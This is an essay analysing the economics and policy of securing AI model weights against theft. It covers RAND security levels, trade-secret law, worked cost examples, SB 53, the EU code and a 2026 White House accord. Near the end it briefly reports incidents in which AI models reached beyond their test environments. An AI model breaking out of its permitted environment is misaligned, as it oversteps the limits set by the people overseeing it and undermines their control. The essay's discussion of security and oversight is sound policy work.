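RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, ranks defenses by the strongest attacker they should stop. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional thieves looking for an easy target, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states. Security Level 5, or SL5, should stop those states' top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from 2026 to specify what that requires, claims only that its defense "could plausibly thwart" them. SL5 covers buildings, staff and suppliers as well as computers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The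 Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

DuPont would have needed a roof only until its builders finished the plant. An AI developer's model can be stolen before it is finished, and the risk has no obvious end. During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, so that they can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. By the time the finished weights are too old to be worth stealing, the developer has usually trained a successor, so it has to pay for security every year. But it also gets years of use from a secure building, whereas DuPont would have taken its roof down or built over it.

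One building can also protect many models. Lemley conceded that a single fence around many secrets can cost less than lawsuits, and that kind of protection suits weights well. Suppose a developer pays an extra $300 million to secure a data center that holds 20 models over its ten-year life. Security then costs $15 million per model, half the price of the $30 million roof in the earlier example.

A developer's other secrets are harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. Weights can be kept in one place, as RAND notes, but developers haven't always done so. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker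 said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

Cost is hard to compare with value for either the roof or the data center. Goldberg gave no figure for the roof, and nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate for any of RAND's five security levels. Nevo and colleagues concluded only that adequate security needs much more investment than companies are on course to make. A forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at Level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and "massive investment". The FAR.AI speaker hoped to make Level 5 possible within three years.

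Even a very expensive defense might look small next to what companies spend on data centers. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers. If security added 2% to a $200 billion budget, it would cost $4 billion. IAPS also warns that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that some features can't be added later. A developer that saves money on security today may have to spend more in a few years, or work in a building it can't secure.

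But a developer compares the cost of security with only its own expected loss, so SL5 may not be worth buying. Suppose SL5 costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2%, and the developer would lose $5 billion in a theft. SL5 then prevents an expected loss of $900 million a year, so the developer, like the owner facing an $80 million roof, won't buy it with or without trade-secret law. If a theft would also cost other people $10 billion, SL5 would prevent $2.7 billion in expected losses a year, more than its price, and society would be better off if the developer bought it.

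Security also hinders researchers, whereas a roof over the plant would hardly have hindered DuPont's chemists. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running finished models, with links that carry data in only one direction. It says that developers could build such a center today with proven technology, but they would have to accept limited outside connections, software that they can't readily change, and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

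Researchers who are still developing a model would find those limits worse because they change software constantly. If a developer pays 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each and security rules waste 5% of their time, the rules cost $50 million a year in salaries alone. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that containing a break-in can mean losing valuable computing time. Such losses are probably why the SL5 standard calls for "productivity-optimised" rules. If the law could safely replace some of these restrictions, the saving might well exceed any saving on locks and cameras.

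### Adding the harm to other people

In the earlier worked example, the law cut the starting chance of theft from 50% to 20%, and the owner of the $100 million secret bought precautions until the chance fell to 10% in either case. Now suppose that a theft also costs other people $900 million. The owner bears none of that loss, so it still stops at 10%. But a theft now costs society $1 billion in total, so another $1 million of security is worth buying whenever it lowers the chance of theft by more than 0.1 percentage points. That remains true until the chance reaches 1%.

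| | Spending on security | Chance of theft | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's choice without the law | $16.1m | 10% | $116.1m |
| Owner's choice with the law | $6.9m | 10% | $106.9m |
| Best for society without the law | $39.1m | 1% | $49.1m |
| Best for society with the law | $30.0m | 1% | $40.0m |

The law still saves $9.2 million, which is a real saving because theft is no more likely than before. But the owner was already spending too little on security, and it now spends less. With the law in place, about $23 million of extra security would prevent $90 million in expected losses, but most of those losses would fall on other people, and the owner has no reason to buy it.

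The table assumes that the law cuts the chance of theft by the same proportion however much the owner spends, and that the owner never has to compensate anyone. If injured people could sue the owner for careless security, it would take part of the $900 million into account and spend more.

The result also depends on each extra million spent on security removing the same share of the remaining chance of theft. When the earlier example instead assumed that later spending was less effective, the law cut the chance of theft from 22% to 14%. In that case, people other than the owner would gain about $74 million from the law. External harm can therefore make trade-secret law more valuable, provided the law reduces theft and not just spending.

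### When the law deters everyone except states

The table also assumes that every theft does the same harm and that the law deters every kind of thief equally. Neither assumption is likely to hold for weights, since prosecutors and courts have little power over a foreign intelligence service.

Suppose instead that a state accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points in the original chance of theft, and criminals, employees and rivals for the other 10. The law deters all the criminals, employees and rivals, but not the state. Security works equally well against everyone. The weights are stolen at most once, so the chances can be added together.

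Without the law, the owner spends $16.1 million, which lowers the chance of theft by the state to 8% and by anyone else to 2%. With the law, only the state might still steal the weights. The owner again spends until the total chance of theft falls to 10%, which now costs $13.9 million, and the chance of theft by the state rises from 8% to 10%.

The owner is content with this because it loses $100 million whoever the thief is, but other people may not be. If the $900 million in external harm occurs only when the state is the thief, the law raises that expected harm from $72 million to $90 million and saves $2.2 million on security, leaving society $15.8 million worse off. On these assumptions, the law does more harm than good whenever a state's theft costs outsiders at least $112 million more than another thief's would.

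This happens because the same guards stop both burglars and spies. Once the law deters burglars, the owner has less reason to pay the guards.

The law would still make theft by a state more likely even if security works less well against a state than against a burglar. If each million dollars removed only about a twentieth of the state's remaining chance of stealing the weights, instead of a tenth, the law would cut spending from $17.6 million to $13.9 million, and the chance of theft by the state would rise from 17% to 20%.

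Cutting defenses against ordinary thieves would probably weaken defenses against states too, because RAND's levels build on one another. A developer that wants to stop a state needs nearly everything that would stop a criminal gang. This answers a better objection, which is that an owner might buy the two sets of defenses separately, so the law would reduce only spending on defenses against ordinary thieves and leave theft by states unchanged.

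### Would a theft hurt other people or help them?

The $900 million is an invented figure, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the external effect is a harm. Friedman and colleagues noted that when a secret gets out, more firms can use it and customers may pay less, which could also be true of weights.

Most writers on weight security expect a theft to hurt people besides the developer, for two reasons. The first is misuse. A developer that sells access to its model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of customers who keep making them, but a thief with its own copy faces neither obstacle. The second is the loss of a strategic lead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points out that AI is becoming part of America's economy, defense and critical infrastructure, and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND made a similar argument about algorithmic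 insights in July 2026, warning that leaks could erode technological leads and in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire.

The two reasons differ in who suffers. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, almost everyone is worse off. If a rival state catches up with the United States, Americans lose an advantage and the other state gains one. An American legislator will naturally count that as a loss, but an economist adding up everyone's welfare would want to know what the other state does with the model. The risk of theft may also cause a wider loss, because a developer that expects to lose its lead to a thief may feel it can't delay a release for safety testing, as it could if its lead were secure.

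No prominent writer seems to have argued in 2025 or 2026 that stealing closed weights would do good, but there are arguments for wider access in general. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* encourages developers to publish weights because start-ups can then adapt a model without depending on its maker, businesses can run it on data that they can't send to outsiders, and academics can do more rigorous experiments. These groups would benefit just as much from weights that a thief had published. But the plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish, and it tells federal agencies to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders.

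The legal scholar Morten argued in 2025 that writers on trade secrecy have judged it mainly from the viewpoint of the companies that produce information and neglected others, such as end users and investors. Morten wasn't writing about weights, but anyone who accepts the argument should count a stolen model's potential users as well as its potential victims.

These benefits are real, but they depend on what the thief does with the weights. A state that steals them for its own agencies will keep them as secret as the developer did, so nobody else gets access. It might instead pass them to its own companies, which could then offer customers a cheaper product. If the thief publishes the weights, start-ups and academics get all the benefits the Action Plan describes, but criminals also get the model.

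The benefits and dangers of a theft also depend on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can already download. A theft changes little for anyone but the owner if the model is barely ahead. If it is far ahead, the effect depends largely on what the model does better. A theft could easily do more good than harm if the model merely wrote better advertisements, but probably not if it were much better at breaking into computers or designing pathogens.

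If the external effect is a benefit, the worked example gives the opposite result. Suppose that a theft costs the owner $100 million but brings other people $60 million. Society then loses only $40 million, and the chance of theft that is best for society is 25%. Without the law, the owner spends $16.1 million when it should spend $6.9 million. With the law, it spends $6.9 million when it should spend nothing. The lower spending is therefore a saving for society, and a further cut would save more.

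### Duties to protect weights for other reasons

Suppose instead that a regulator, worried about the external harm, makes the owner keep spending $16.1 million after the law has cut the original chance of theft from 50% to 20%. The chance of theft then falls to 4%, instead of staying at 10%. The owner spends $9.2 million more than it would choose to, which prevents $60 million in expected losses if a theft costs society $1 billion. If the law deters everyone except states, the same rule keeps the chance of theft by a state at 8% instead of letting it rise to 10%.

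This assumes that the owner spends the money as usefully as it would have by choice, but a company forced to spend may not. Under such a rule, the law reduces theft but does not reduce spending on security.

A regulator could limit the risk of theft instead of setting the level of spending. To keep the chance of theft at 4%, the owner would have to spend $25.3 million without the law and $16.1 million with it. The law would again save $9.2 million, without making other people less safe. The substitution argument is much stronger under such a rule, at least for thieves whom the law can deter.

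California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, does neither. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, and a developer can lower its own standard as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

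SB 53 may still discourage cuts to security spending, because a developer has to announce them. A developer's published framework could also be used against it in a trade-secret case. If it had set strict rules for securing its weights and then ignored them, the defendant would argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a limit on risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply. Signatories promise to keep the risks from model theft at an acceptable level and to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers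 they expect. This is roughly RAND's Level 3, with some room for developers to decide that they don't expect attacks by states. The code also recommends specific protections for unreleased weights, such as a register of every place that holds a copy.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. That makes sense for a rule about external harm, because a thief would gain no dangerous ability that wasn't already free to download. Trade-secret law has no such exemption. The owner of a less capable model can sue whoever steals it, because the model may still be worth money.

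The White House accord of September 2026 seems to leave out weights. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a nearly complete account of its text, and the account mentions neither weights nor theft. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to put internal controls on their models and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The accord refers to cybersecurity, but as an area in which companies should monitor what their models can do. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

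The companies have since agreed to voluntary deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each should hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there are no penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

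That freedom also lets them include weight security in the January standards. They have a good reason to, because none of the accord's controls would apply to a copy running in a thief's data center.
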